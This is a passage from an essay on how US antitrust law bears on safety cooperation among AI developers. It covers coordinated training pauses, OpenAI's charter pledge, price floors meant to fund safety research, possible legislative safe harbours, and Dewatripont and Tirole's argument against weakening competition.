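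Voluntary cooperation carries no such penalty, and it has mostly involved activities that cost developers few sales. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that supports safety research and arranges information-sharing among its members. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems. Felstead points out that they tested only models already on sale, so neither company had to give a rival access to an unreleased product or delay a launch.

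An agreement to hold back products would cost more and could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are normally illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without considering their benefits.

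Felstead applies these rules to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would pause work on similar models when one model showed dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause.

| How developers pause | What holds them to it | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | Public pressure | Little, if there is no hidden agreement |
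| They sign a joint contract | The contract | Considerable, since it restricts output |
| Each signs with the same auditor | Separate contracts | Still a concern, with a better case for the rule of reason |
| The law requires it | Legal penalties | None for complying |

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help, and the promise could then become an agreement between the two to restrict output.

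Two developers might also want to agree on a minimum price so that both could pay for safety research out of the extra profit, which economists call rents. Felstead warns that courts could treat this as price fixing, whatever the developers meant to do with the money.

Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation, such as testing one another's models or reporting accidents, would probably survive a legal challenge. But legal uncertainty can still deter companies, and it grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. He wants new guidelines that cover AI safety. These would give limited protection, since private companies and state governments can also bring antitrust cases.

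Congress could offer firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. The act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that are temporary, transparent, open to review and tied to a specific danger. He also supports a draft bill that would let developers share information about the risks of frontier models, modeled on a 2015 law for cybersecurity threats.

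One reason to keep an exception for pauses narrow is that pausing saves developers money. Suppose that 30 of the 50 cents in each developer's fixed costs go on training. If all four developers in a market of 100 million people stop training for two months, each saves $60 million and none loses customers, because none has a better model to offer. Even a developer with no interest in safety would welcome such a pause, while customers would wait longer for better models and pay the same price for the old ones. An outside auditor could help by deciding when a pause may begin and when it must end.

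### Sheltering the most careful developers

Dewatripont and Tirole doubt that weakening competition would make suppliers more ethical. Their irrelevance result implies that it would raise prices without making most suppliers more careful. It could help suppliers whose principles leave them only just breaking even, but Dewatripont and Tirole would rather protect those suppliers directly. They also suggest that nonprofits and for-profit firms should not compete in the same markets when the aim is to encourage ethical behavior.

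A government could reserve some public contracts for AI developers that meet a high standard of caution. With μ at $2 and a market of 100 million people, a contract with a profit of $20 million a month would keep a developer with a $2 handicap in business. But only 13% of customers would use its assistant, and the rest would continue to use less cautious ones. The contract might be worthwhile if the aim is to preserve a careful developer that can show what is possible or set a standard for later laws. It would do little to stop attackers, who would use another developer's model.

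Choosing which developers to protect is also difficult. A government can easily check a hospital's legal form, but a developer's caution may be hard to see from outside, and a company that wanted the contract could behave well only until it won. A protected developer would also have some of the slack that makes market power risky. Dewatripont and Tirole recommend making suppliers' ethical choices more transparent, which would help a government check what it was paying for and help customers, workers and investors who care about those choices.

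Their case for leaving competition policy alone is weaker for AI than for many other industries. It assumes that the cost of a trait grows in proportion to sales, which isn't true of safety research, and that suppliers don't differ much in greed. They acknowledge that a policymaker with ethical concerns might reconsider this if opening a market brought in suppliers that face different rules. An AI developer bound by strict safety laws may have to compete with open-weight models from countries without such laws, and a government that wants its laws to work may have to restrict some of that competition.
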